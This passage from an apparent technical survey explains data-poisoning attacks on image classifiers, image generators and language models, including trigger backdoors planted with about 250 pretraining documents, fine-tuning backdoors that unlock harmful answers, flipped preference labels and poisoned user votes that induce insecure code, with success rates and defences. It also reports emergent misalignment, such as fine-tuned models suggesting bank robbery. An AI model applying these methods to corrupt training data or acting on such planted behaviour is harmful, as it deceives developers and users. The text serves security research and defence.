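The last row assumes that the added examples are genuine, but an attacker can also add false ones, like the 100 newsletters. People are bad at spotting altered inputs, even when they are looking for tampering. Han and colleagues cite a test in which 48 professional annotators inspected the results of 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the examples whose inputs had changed but whose labels had not.

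### Feature collision

The early layers of an image classifier turn a picture into a list of numbers, called its features, and the last layer uses the features to choose a class. Developers often download early layers that are already trained and train only the last layer on their own pictures, which is a form of transfer learning.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, attacked this kind of training. The attacker picks a target picture t, such as a fish that the model should call a dog, and a base picture b of a real dog. The attacker then looks for the picture x that minimises

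‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²,

where f gives a picture's features and β is a constant. The first term makes the features of x resemble those of the fish, and the second keeps its pixels close to those of the dog. A person therefore labels x "dog", correctly. Training moves the boundary until x is on the dog side, and the fish, which has nearly the same features, usually ends up there too.

Shafahi and colleagues tested this on a network that separated dogs from fish. They ran 1,099 trials, each with a different target, and a single altered picture among 1,801 training examples worked every time. Average accuracy on other pictures fell by only 0.2 percentage points, from 99.5%. The attacker needed to know the downloaded layers but not the rest of the training data. The researchers warn that 100% success is not generally possible. Their network's last layer had more weights (2,048) than there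 were training examples, so it could fit every example, including the altered one.

The attack was much weaker when all the layers of a small network were retrained on CIFAR-10. The early layers changed so that the altered picture's features moved back among those of its own class, while the target's features stayed where they were. Getting a bird classified as a dog about 60% of the time took 50 altered dog pictures, each with a copy of the bird laid over it at 30% opacity, even though the network started from trained weights.

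Another weakness, noted in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019), is that the developer's early layers may differ from the ones the attacker used. The collision also leaves evidence, because the altered dog picture's features lie among those of fish. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) uses this to find altered pictures by comparing each picture's label with the labels of its nearest neighbours in feature space.

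### Gradient matching

The simplest way to make a model call an otter a dog is to add the otter's picture to the training set with the label "dog", but someone checking the labels would notice. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) instead altered correctly labelled pictures of dogs so that training on them would push the model's weights in the same direction as training on the mislabelled otter.

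The attacker minimises 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the gradient from the otter labelled "dog" and the total gradient from the altered dogs with their correct labels. The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In the spam example, the gradients have one component for each of the words "prize", "claim", "ceremony" and "expenses". The gradient from the mislabelled spam message points in the direction (1, 1, 0, 0), and the total gradient from the two wanted emails points in the direction (1, 1, 1, 1). The cosine is 0.71, so the attacker's objective is 0.29.

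Geiping and colleagues proved that if the angle between the gradients stays below 90° and the training steps are small enough, every step that fits the training set also reduces the loss for the otter labelled "dog". The attacker can't guarantee this angle, because they align the gradients at one set of weights, taken from a separately trained model, while the developer's training passes through weights the attacker never sees. The researchers found that the average cosine of this angle stayed positive throughout training on the poisoned data, but turned negative after the first phase on clean data.

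This attack works on networks trained from scratch. On ImageNet, it succeeded 80% of the time after altering 0.05% of the training pictures by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels per pixel. Preparing the pictures took less than four hours on one graphics processor. The researchers also uploaded a poisoned dataset to Google's Cloud AutoML, a service whose models they could not inspect. With a larger limit of 32 levels, the resulting model ranked the attacker's class first in one of five runs and in the top five in all of them.

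The table compares the two methods on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the training pictures altered. The first three rows come from Geiping and colleagues, and the second and third use a 2020 benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues.

| Test | Largest pixel change | Feature collision | Gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, from scratch | 16 | 1% | 90% |
| Benchmark, ResNet-18, from scratch | 8 | 0% | 45% |
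| Benchmark, VGG11, from scratch | 8 | 3% | 8% |
| Han and colleagues (2026), ResNet-18 | 8 to 22 | 15–35% (transfer learning) | 75–100% (from scratch) |

The success rate on VGG11 was low because the attacker had prepared the pictures on a ResNet-18. Preparing them on six models of three types raised the rate to 35%. Success also depends on whether the attacker anticipates the random crops and flips that developers apply to training pictures. In one test, crops and flips lowered the success rate of gradient matching from 100% to 32.5%, but an attacker who also applied them while preparing the pictures succeeded 91% of the time.

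Geiping and colleagues found that outlier filters did little better than guessing, because the altered pictures were spread out like clean ones. Adding noise to the gradients during training helped, but enough noise to bring the attack's success rate below 15% also lowered the model's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

Han and colleagues got a more hopeful result by giving the defender two confirmed poisoned pictures and 20 confirmed clean ones. Their method, SAGE, removed at least 480 of the 500 altered pictures and reduced the success rate of gradient matching to 0–5%. The comparison has a problem, though, because the defended and undefended models may have differed in some way other than the removed pictures. Deep k-NN also reduced the success rate, to 5–10%, even though it removed less than 0.5% of the training set and found only 19 to 56 altered pictures on average. With Deep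 k-NN, accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by about five percentage points, which is hard to explain by so few removals.

### Backdoors with wrong labels and with right ones

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) changed both the input and the label. They added copies of handwritten digits to the training data, with a bright pixel or small pattern in one corner as a trigger, and gave the copies wrong labels. The trained network then assigned the planted label to over 99% of new digits with the trigger. For a street-sign classifier, they used a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The classifier identified 90% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs, and its average accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a clean model. When they stuck a Post-it note on a real stop sign, the classifier identified it as a speed-limit sign with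 95% confidence.

The attacker in *BadNets* is a contractor who trains the model for a customer. For some of the digit attacks, Gu and colleagues had to adjust the training settings, which someone who only supplies data cannot do. But in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) planted the same sort of backdoor through the data alone, using about 75 mislabelled pictures, or 0.15% of CIFAR-10.

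*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) shows that the success of such a trigger depends on the share of poisoned data, the size and direction of the change that the trigger makes to the input, and the distribution of clean inputs. The best direction is the one in which clean inputs become rare fastest. If clean inputs never vary in some direction, a trigger in that direction can be arbitrarily small. This fits the digit experiment, where the corner was always dark in ordinary images and a single bright pixel was enough.

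Wrong labels make these backdoors fairly easy to find. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 clean pictures and used it to rank a training set of 50,000 pictures by loss. About 20 of the 100 poisoned pictures were among the 300 with the highest loss, and a person checking those 300 could see that the poisoned ones had the wrong labels.

An attacker could avoid this by putting the trigger only on pictures that already belong to the chosen class, but that alone hardly works. Even with the trigger on a quarter of a class's pictures, the attack's success rate passed 50% for only one class in ten. This is probably because the model can already recognise a clear photograph of a bird, so the residual is small and training adds little weight to the trigger.

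Turner and colleagues therefore made the pictures harder to classify before adding the trigger. One method used an image generator to blend each picture slightly toward another class. The other, which worked better, changed the pixels to raise the loss of a separately trained classifier. The result still looks like a bird to a person, but the model relies on the trigger to fit the label. With 75 such pictures, the attack success rate passed 50% for half of the classes. A fainter trigger, repeated in all four corners to survive cropping and flipping, needed about 300 pictures. Accuracy on clean pictures did not noticeably change. To check that the model relied on the trigger, the researchers removed it from the poisoned pictures and found that the model's loss on them stayed high throughout training.

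Later tests of this attack gave conflicting results. Geiping and colleagues report benchmark results in which it succeeded 0–2% of the time. In *HaS-Nets* (2020), the version that uses an image generator succeeded 61% of the time on pictures of clothing and 93% on CIFAR-10 when a quarter of the target class was poisoned. The defence proposed in that paper lowered these rates to 11% and 12%.

Newer clean-label backdoors are stronger. Han and colleagues tested four that altered 1% of CIFAR-10 and found success rates of 90–94% without a defence. The SAGE defence lowered those rates to 13–46%, but it was much less effective than it had been against gradient matching. For three of the four, the attacker chooses which pictures to alter, because some contribute more to the attack than others.

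### Image generators

An image generator can be trained without labels. It learns to produce pictures like those in its training set, so the pictures serve as the answers. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (Mohus, Li and Yang, 2025) describes an earlier attack on a model that turns one picture into another. The attackers put red traffic lights in the input pictures and green ones in the matching outputs, and the model learned to turn red lights green. They had to control both pictures in each pair.

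Mohus and colleagues propose an attack that only swaps some genuine pictures for other genuine ones. Suppose a training set has 400 portraits, 100 for each combination of open or closed mouth and lipstick or no lipstick. The attacker swaps 50 open-mouthed portraits without lipstick for 50 with lipstick, and 50 closed-mouthed portraits with lipstick for 50 without.

| | Lipstick | No lipstick |
|---|---|---|
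| Mouth open | 100 → 150 | 100 → 50 |
| Mouth closed | 100 → 50 | 100 → 150 |

There are still 200 open mouths and 200 faces with lipstick, but the correlation between the two has risen from 0 to 0.5.

The researchers did this with a large set of celebrity photographs and trained ten clean and ten poisoned models for each setting. The average correlation between an open mouth and lipstick rose from 0.13 to 0.48 in pictures from one generator, Diffusion-GAN, and from 0.02 to 0.20 in pictures from another, DDPM-IP. The attack needs far more data than gradient matching. For another pair of features, the full attack replaced 58% of the training pictures. When the researchers varied the share that the attacker controlled, the effect was statistically significant only above 10%.

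Mohus and colleagues also argue that the attack is hard to notice, but their evidence for this is weaker. They found no significant change in how often each feature appeared in the generated faces. However, the share of faces with high cheekbones ranged from 6% to 51% across 20 models, so comparing ten models with ten others could miss a large shift. The poisoned Diffusion-GAN models also scored significantly worse on a standard measure of image quality, though the researchers argue that a developer would have no clean model to compare them with.

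### Do these attacks form one class?

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) covers all of these attacks with one version of the nested problem described earlier, in which the attacker chooses from a permitted collection of altered training sets. Fixing the inputs gives label flipping, and fixing the labels gives a clean-label attack. In the most general version, the attacker can replace up to n examples with anything.

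A guarantee that holds whichever n training examples an attacker replaces also holds if the attacker flips n labels or alters n pictures instead. So far, Sosnin and colleagues have computed exact guarantees only for small linear models, with the starting weights and the order of the examples fixed. A guarantee that assumes ordinary training would not cover the contractor in *BadNets* when he changes the training settings.

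How a change can be detected depends on the evidence it leaves in the data. A label audit can find the truck labelled "deer" and the stop sign labelled "speed limit", but it would miss the altered dogs, whose labels are correct. Comparing features can expose a dog image whose features resemble those of fish images. It would not expose the attack on the celebrity photographs, because every picture is genuine and only the combinations have changed.

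To find those changes, a developer would have to count how often features occur together. Mohus and colleagues consider this infeasible in practice, although 40 labelled features make only 780 pairs. Features that nobody has labelled are harder to check. The developer would also have to know which associations are natural, as with the cats in hats.

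## Text, preferences and user feedback as labels for language models

Developers train a language model in several stages, each with a different source of labels. The labels are often part of the text itself, so there may be no separate column of labels to audit.

| Stage | Input | What serves as the label | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The text so far | The next token | Whoever wrote the text |
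| Supervised fine-tuning | A prompt | Each token of an example answer | Contractors, or another model |
| Preference training | A prompt and two answers | The answer that someone preferred | Annotators or users |
| Reinforcement learning | A prompt and the model's own answer | A score | A reward model, a test program or a judging model |

### From the next token to a score

Suppose a web page contains the sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney". After the first five words, the label is "Sydney", the next word on the page. If the model gave "Sydney" a probability of 0.01, the loss is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, and the update raises that probability. The claim about Australia is false, but the label matches the page, so comparing the training file with the page would reveal no error.

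Fine-tuning uses the same loss, but developers usually compute it only on the answer's tokens. Whoever writes the answer therefore chooses the label for every token in it.

Developers often use preference labels to train a separate reward model, which scores each answer. This is the first step of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The usual assumption is that people prefer one answer to another with a probability equal to the sigmoid of the difference between the answers' scores (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025, *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*). If the first answer scores 2 and the second scores 1, the probability that people prefer the first is 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the label marks the first answer as preferred and 1.31 if someone has flipped the label.

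In the second step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty of strength τ keeps the model close to a reference model. The best policy under this penalty gives each answer its reference probability multiplied by e^(score/τ), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Small errors in the score can therefore have large effects. With τ = 0.1, overrating one answer by 0.2 multiplies its odds relative to any other answer by e², or about 7.4. Direct preference optimization (DPO), described earlier, aims for the same policy without a separate reward model.

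The score can also come from a program that runs tests on the model's code, or from another language model that judges its essays. The score stands in for the quality of the answer, as a label does for the ground truth. If a broken program passes the tests, training makes the model more likely to write broken programs of that kind.

A false preference label can affect the language model through the reward model. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes an attack that flips the preference labels on one topic, so the reward model scores answers on that topic too high or too low. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) studies attackers who add new preference pairs to the data, and measures the effect on both the reward model and the language model.

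### A backdoor from 250 documents

Studies of poisoned pretraining data used to assume that the attacker controls a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million poisoned tokens. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the number of planted documents matters more than their share.

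The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter for each size, a common rule for making the best use of computing power, and also tried half and twice that amount for the two smaller sizes. In each of these eight set-ups, they planted 100, 250 or 500 documents at random positions in the training data. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in all.

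Each planted document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The random tokens were also the labels for the text after the trigger. The documents were meant to make a model write gibberish when the trigger appears in a prompt and normally otherwise.

Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, and it is high for random text. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 planted documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

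The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. The larger model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text, but this did not protect it. The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training in all the models, after they had processed a similar number of planted documents.

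A second set of experiments used a trigger that makes the model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a saved copy. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen in training. When many of these examples fell in the same batch, the attack needed more of them. The researchers suspect the attack requires a certain number of separate training updates on poisoned data.

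The amount of clean text the model had already been trained on made little difference. Copies of the model saved about a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway through and near the end all acquired the backdoor after four batches of purely poisoned data.

Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. In one run, the attack's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean updates, so each doubling of that number lowered the rate by about the same amount. How quickly the rate fell depended on how the researchers had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier data, even though it started at almost 100% in every case. They had too few runs to explain the differences.

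### The same test during fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. In each training set, half of the harmful questions contained the trigger and had a harmful answer, while the other half had no trigger and were answered with a refusal. The remaining examples were harmless. Enlarging the set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. The formula they fitted to the results gives a 50% success rate with about 17 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 20 in a set of 100,000. They warn that slightly different data could lead to a different formula.

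Researchers repeated the language-switching attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. With training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, it took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to push the success rate above 80%. The learning rate mattered more than the amount of clean data. Lowering the learning rate to a sixteenth of its original value raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

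The order of the examples also mattered. When the poisoned examples came first and enough harmless ones followed, the Llama backdoor faded almost completely.

Training against the planted behaviour worked much faster. A hundred German questions with English answers were enough to cut the success rate of the language-switching attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and similar training cut the Pythia attack's success rate to nearly zero. In these tests, however, the researchers knew which behaviour to correct.

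Souly and colleagues chose gibberish for the main experiment because they could measure it during pretraining. They could not have measured a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers at that stage, because the model has not yet learned to refuse. Producing gibberish is simple and fairly harmless, so the experiment does not show that 250 documents could make a model write subtly insecure code. It also does not show that the backdoor would survive the later training of a commercial chatbot. They cite mixed evidence on survival. Yiming Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that gibberish backdoors from pretraining persisted through later training, while backdoors that unlock harmful answers mostly did not.

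Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and 1 million web pages to get 250 documents into a training set.

### Flipped comparisons

Preference labels are harder to check than factual claims, such as a page naming Sydney as the capital of Australia. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that preferences are subjective and that there is no gold standard to compare them with. People also often give this feedback anonymously. A label flipped by an attacker can therefore look like a difference of taste.

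Attackers can change a model's style by flipping preference labels. *On the Exploitability of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2023) describes an attack that makes a model write longer answers when a question begins with "How". The poisoned model's answers were longer than a clean model's for 70.15% of test questions with this trigger and for 54.37% of those without it.

Kusaka and colleagues asked how few flips an attacker needs for a given effect. They assume a reward model that scores an answer by a weighted sum of its fixed features. The labels then affect the best-fitting weights only through one sum per feature. Two sets of flips that change these sums by the same amounts produce the same reward model, so an attacker can look for the smaller set. For example, flipping one comparison whose answers differ by 3 units in some feature has the same effect as flipping three comparisons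 whose answers differ by 1 unit in that feature, if nothing else differs.

The attacker saves the most flips when labels far outnumber features, because there are then many equivalent sets of flips to choose from. Kusaka and colleagues proved that, for a fixed target, richer features never lower the minimum number of flips.

They tested the method on an existing attack that flips 5% of the labels to make answers longer. This time they trained whole language models with DPO, so the features could change during training and the theory applied only approximately. The table shows how much longer the answers were than those of a model trained on the original labels.

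| Dataset and model | Flips saved | Extra length, original attack | Extra length, fewer flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 13.4% | 44% | 40% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-7b | 10.6% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-13b | 8.2% | 25% | 37% |
| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 30.4% | 55% | 27% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7b | 29.8% | 108% | 87% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-13b | 20.0% | 163% | 127% |

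HH-RLHF has 160,800 comparisons, so the original attack flipped about 8,000 labels, and the version with the fewest flips changed about 5,600. On Phi-3.5-mini, however, the attack with 30% fewer flips had half the effect. On a third dataset, with 3,820 comparisons, the method did not reduce the number of flips because the models had more features than there were training examples.

These attacks still need thousands of flips, far more than the 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues. *PoisonBench* (Fu, 2025) reports that the effect of poisoned preference data increases with its share of the dataset, and that larger models are not always more resistant. The first finding does not settle whether the share or the number of poisoned examples matters, because in a dataset of fixed size the two rise together.

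Developers can limit the damage from false preference labels without knowing which labels are false. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) removes or downweights the comparisons that would change the gradient most if their labels were flipped.

### Votes on the model's own answers

A chatbot user has less control over the training data than an annotator with access to the dataset. The user can write prompts and vote answers up or down, but the model writes the answers. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a user could plant a false claim or a bad habit in the model.

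The simulated attacker asks the model to choose at random between a normal answer and a false one, such as a claim about an invented animal called a wag, then upvotes the false one when it appears. The random choice matters because an upvote can reinforce the false answer only if the model produces it, and has little effect if the model already produces it every time. Zephyr-7B, the model in the main experiments, included the false answer in 68% of its replies to such prompts.

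For comparison, Hillel and colleagues first put poisoned examples directly into the training data, which an ordinary user cannot do. Most of the experiments used 2,000 training examples, 200 of them poisoned and the rest from a public preference dataset. The training method, KTO, learns from individual upvotes or downvotes.

| What the attacker planted | Attacker's access | Poisoned choice, multiple choice | Poisoned output, open-ended |
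|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | Training data | 97% | 93% |
| Claims about invented things | Prompts and votes | 51–65% | Mostly failed |
| False financial news | Prompts and votes | 81% | Mostly failed |
| Insecure code | Prompts and votes | 53% | 60% |

Before the attack, the model chose the false claim about an invented thing 5% of the time. Prompts that contained only the random choice raised this to 51%, and adding the question the attacker wanted to influence raised it to 65%. Scores on a short general-knowledge test hardly changed.

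The false financial news started from a higher baseline, with the model choosing it 34% of the time before the attack, because small models often guess when asked about current markets. The 53% figure for insecure code is close to an even choice between the two options, so the open-ended result is more worrying. The model switched off a check that protects the connection to a website in 60% of the programs it wrote.

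Planting a claim that the model would repeat in its own words was much harder. With up to 5,000 examples, 40% of them poisoned, the model went back to its original answers about invented things and financial news. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, 16% of the open-ended answers were false. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen a habit the model already has, such as a common coding shortcut, than to override its existing knowledge.

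The researchers also repeated the attack on invented things with DPO. They describe the effect as comparable, but the figures are much lower, at 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open-ended answers. They simulated all the votes and did not test a commercial system, which might filter feedback before training on it.

### A fixed number or a fixed share?

Souly and colleagues found that the number of planted documents needed for an attack hardly depends on the amount of clean data, while a theoretical result on preference data seems to show the opposite. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who adds preference pairs to a clean dataset so that the trained model follows a chosen target policy. Yang and colleagues summarize the result as showing that the number of added pairs has to grow linearly with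 the dataset.

The theorems are weaker than this summary. The terms that grow with the dataset are in the upper bounds, which show how many added pairs are enough but not that the attacker needs that many. Nika and colleagues also prove a lower bound for DPO, but it subtracts the size of the clean dataset, so it falls as the dataset grows and eventually no longer rules out any number of added pairs. Their construction does show that the number of added pairs depends on how strongly the clean data pull the model away from the target policy. If the clean data already lead to that policy, the attacker needs no pairs at all.

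In a simple case, the number of labels an attacker needs does grow in proportion to the number of clean labels. Suppose 100 clean labels rank answer A above answer B, and an attacker adds labels that rank B above A. A reward model that fits the labels gives B a probability equal to the share of labels that rank it higher, just as the spam filter settled at 0.7. To raise B to 80%, the attacker needs 400 labels against 100 clean ones, or 4,000 against 1,000.

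Suppose the attacker wants the reward model to favour any answer that contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase, and the phrase has its own weight. The gradient from each pair is the residual times the difference between the two answers' features. No clean answer contains the phrase, so the difference in that feature is 0 for every clean pair, and so is the gradient for the phrase's weight. Clean pairs therefore leave that weight unchanged, however many there are.

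Then only the penalty on large weights limits the attacker. For a dataset with no clean pairs, Nika and colleagues show that λ‖ω‖²/0.278 ideally chosen pairs are enough to train the reward model to the target weights, where λ is the strength of the penalty and ‖ω‖² is the sum of the squared target weights. If λ is 1 and the only target weight is 5, 90 pairs are enough. The same number is enough to set the weight of a phrase that no clean answer contains, however large the clean dataset is.

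This suggests an explanation for the two results, though none of these papers proves it. The number of poisoned examples may have to grow with the amount of clean data when the clean data contradict the planted behaviour, but may stay nearly constant when the clean data contain nothing about it.

Several findings fit this interpretation:

- **Rare directions.** *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026), a theoretical study of simpler classifiers, finds that a backdoor works best when its trigger lies in a direction in which the data vary little. Clean examples then have little effect on the weights that respond to the trigger.
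- **A claim without a trigger.** When Hillel and colleagues mixed 100 poisoned votes about financial news with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. They found that success depended mainly on the number of poisoned votes, and suggest that the ordinary feedback was "largely orthogonal" to it.
- **Correction by contradiction.** In Souly and colleagues' tests, 100 examples that contradicted the German-switching behaviour removed most of it from GPT-3.5 Turbo, while unrelated clean text wore the Pythia backdoor away only slowly.
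- **Flipped labels.** Yang and colleagues' minimum number of flips is proportional to the gradient of the clean data at the attacker's target. Including every clean pair twice doubles the data's part of that gradient, so the minimum roughly doubles too.

General damage to a model's writing also seems to depend on the share of training data that is poisoned. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measured how much poisoning raised perplexity on clean text. The poison had no trigger, so ordinary text constantly contradicted it. The relative increase in perplexity was roughly Cε^a, where ε is the poisoned share and C and a are fitted numbers.

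The simplest theory predicts a = 2, because a small share ε of poisoned data moves the weights by an amount proportional to ε, and the loss near its minimum rises with the square of that distance. Reducing the poisoned share to a tenth should therefore reduce the damage to a hundredth. But Halder and colleagues found exponents that were not whole numbers and that changed with model size and training time. They show that such exponents can arise when rare, extreme examples contain much of the useful information. Their experiments used larger poisoned shares than a backdoor needs.

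Nika and colleagues' result may also differ from Souly and colleagues' because Nika and colleagues' attacker has to reproduce a whole policy, while a backdoor has to change one behaviour. Large models also learn more from each example, which could offset the larger amount of clean text they read. Faster learning cannot be the whole explanation, because the 600-million- and 2-billion-parameter models gave similar results when trained on half or twice the usual amount of text.

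Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment did not directly test the interpretation. It included refusals that contradicted the harmful answers, but the number of refusals always equalled the number of poisoned examples, and only the harmless material grew a hundredfold. A direct test would keep the poisoned examples fixed and increase the number of refusals, first without the trigger and then with it.

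## What a language model does with a label it knows is false

An image classifier trained from scratch learns only from its training data, and it can memorize wrong labels along with correct ones. A language model has usually finished pretraining before anyone fine-tunes it. If a developer then trains it to answer "Madrid" when asked where the Eiffel Tower is, the label contradicts many pages in its pretraining data.

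Suppose a pretrained model gives the correct answer to a yes-or-no question a probability of 0.95, and a labeller who is wrong 20% of the time picks the other answer. By Bayes' rule, the odds on the correct answer should fall by a factor of four, from 19:1 to 4.75:1, which is a probability of 0.83. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't make this calculation. It starts from the pretrained weights, but its loss has no term for the evidence behind them, so repeated updates keep pushing the output toward the label.

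### Stated and retained answers

A fine-tuned model may give the false answer in one setting and the true one in another, so researchers test it in three ways. They ask an open question and read the reply. They offer several options and record the probability the model gives each one. They also train a probe, a simple classifier that tries to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity. Researchers who write that a model "knows" or "believes" something often mean the second or third measurement. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) cites earlier work reporting that probes can detect when a model asserts something it internally represents as false.

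In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. Their most effective method fine-tuned the model on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated the fact as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. One set of documents gave 450°F as the usual temperature for baking cakes, instead of 350°F. Plausible falsehoods like this affected related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and usually persisted through four rounds of argument with another model.

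Blatant falsehoods were less stable. A model trained on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text. The model's internal activity also differed between such falsehoods and genuine knowledge.

### Five grades of wrong answer

Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, tested how the degree of falsehood affects a model. They collected questions about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports, and had the model write wrong answers and then make them worse in three rewrites. Another model rated the answers for wrongness, and the researchers sorted them into five grades. These examples come from a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B:

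| Grade | Arithmetic problem (correct answer 108) | Where is the Eiffel Tower? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | Madrid |
| 3 | 324 | London |
| 5 | 240 | Floating in the Gulf of Mexico |

The grades take account of the reasoning as well as the final number, so 240 can rank as more wrong than 324.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on each grade separately, then tested it on new questions from the same domain. The three measurements disagreed:

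| Measurement | Result after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Open answers | Wrong, at about the grade used in training |
| Multiple-choice probabilities | Still favour the true answer |
| Probe | Trained answers become harder to tell from true ones as the grade rises |

Fine-tuning also changed the model's answers to unrelated questions. After training on the mildest grade of wrong mathematics, 4% of these answers were misaligned, meaning roughly that they expressed harmful intentions or encouraged harmful acts. The figure was over 60% after training on the worst grade. In all four domains, the model became more misaligned when the training answers were ones to which it had originally given less probability. This correlation's magnitude was above 0.8 on one set of test questions and above 0.7 on another. General-knowledge scores hardly changed, apart from a modest loss after some of the trivia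 training, so damage to the model's abilities is unlikely to explain the result.

### One false fact in two framings

Developers rarely train on thousands of deliberately wrong answers, but they do update individual facts. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues therefore chose 12 facts that the original model clearly represented as true, such as the result of the 2016 Brexit referendum, and made two datasets of false answers for each. A model wrote the answers in both datasets by following instructions that the researchers removed before training.

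The instructions for the "instructed" dataset were to give wrong answers based on a false claim, such as that Remain had won, and never to admit that the claim was false. The instructions for the "immersive" dataset described a world in which the claim was true, including the consequences, and told the writing model that it knew this.

Models trained on either dataset asserted the false fact. On test questions from the UK AI Security Institute, the immersive dataset caused less misalignment than the other for 11 of the 12 facts and about the same amount for the one about mitochondria. On the other set of questions, it caused less for all 12, though the difference was close to zero for three.

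For each model trained on the instructed version, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues measured how far the probe still scored the true fact above the false one. Models with larger margins were more misaligned, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.77 on the two sets of questions. Pluto was an exception, causing more misalignment than its margin predicted. The researchers conclude that misalignment seems to come from asserting something the model still represents as false.

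However, the relationship between misalignment and the probe results was opposite in the two experiments. Misalignment was highest in the first for the grades where the probe had the most trouble telling the trained answers from true ones, and in the second for the facts where the probe separated true from false most clearly. The stated answer conflicts with the multiple-choice probabilities in the first experiment and with the probe in the second, so it is hard to treat either the probabilities or the probe as the measure of what the model believes.

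The two framings may also differ in ways unrelated to belief. A model told to deceive wrote the instructed answers, and its wording may carry traces of that instruction. A classifier that only counted words told the two datasets apart with 89% accuracy, but with 60% accuracy on a fact it had not seen. Filters for harmful content flagged at most about 2% of the answers in any false dataset, so they gave no warning of the misalignment.

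### Wrong advice, and how much of it

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues built on a 2025 finding by Jan Betley and colleagues that GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code, which Betley's team called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect from training models on wrong advice in eight domains, including health, law and car maintenance. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Models trained on correct advice did not become misaligned.

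In these tests, subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, which seems to contradict the five-grade experiment. The scoring may explain part of the difference, because Wang and colleagues counted absurd answers as incoherent, not misaligned, and training on obvious errors produced more absurd answers. Bad medical advice is also more dangerous than a wrong arithmetic answer, so these datasets differ in how dangerous they are as well as how false.

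Wang and colleagues also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers. The model became misaligned even though it had no deceptive writer's text to imitate. Misalignment can therefore arise without traces of a deceptive writer, although such traces could still contribute to the difference between the two framings.

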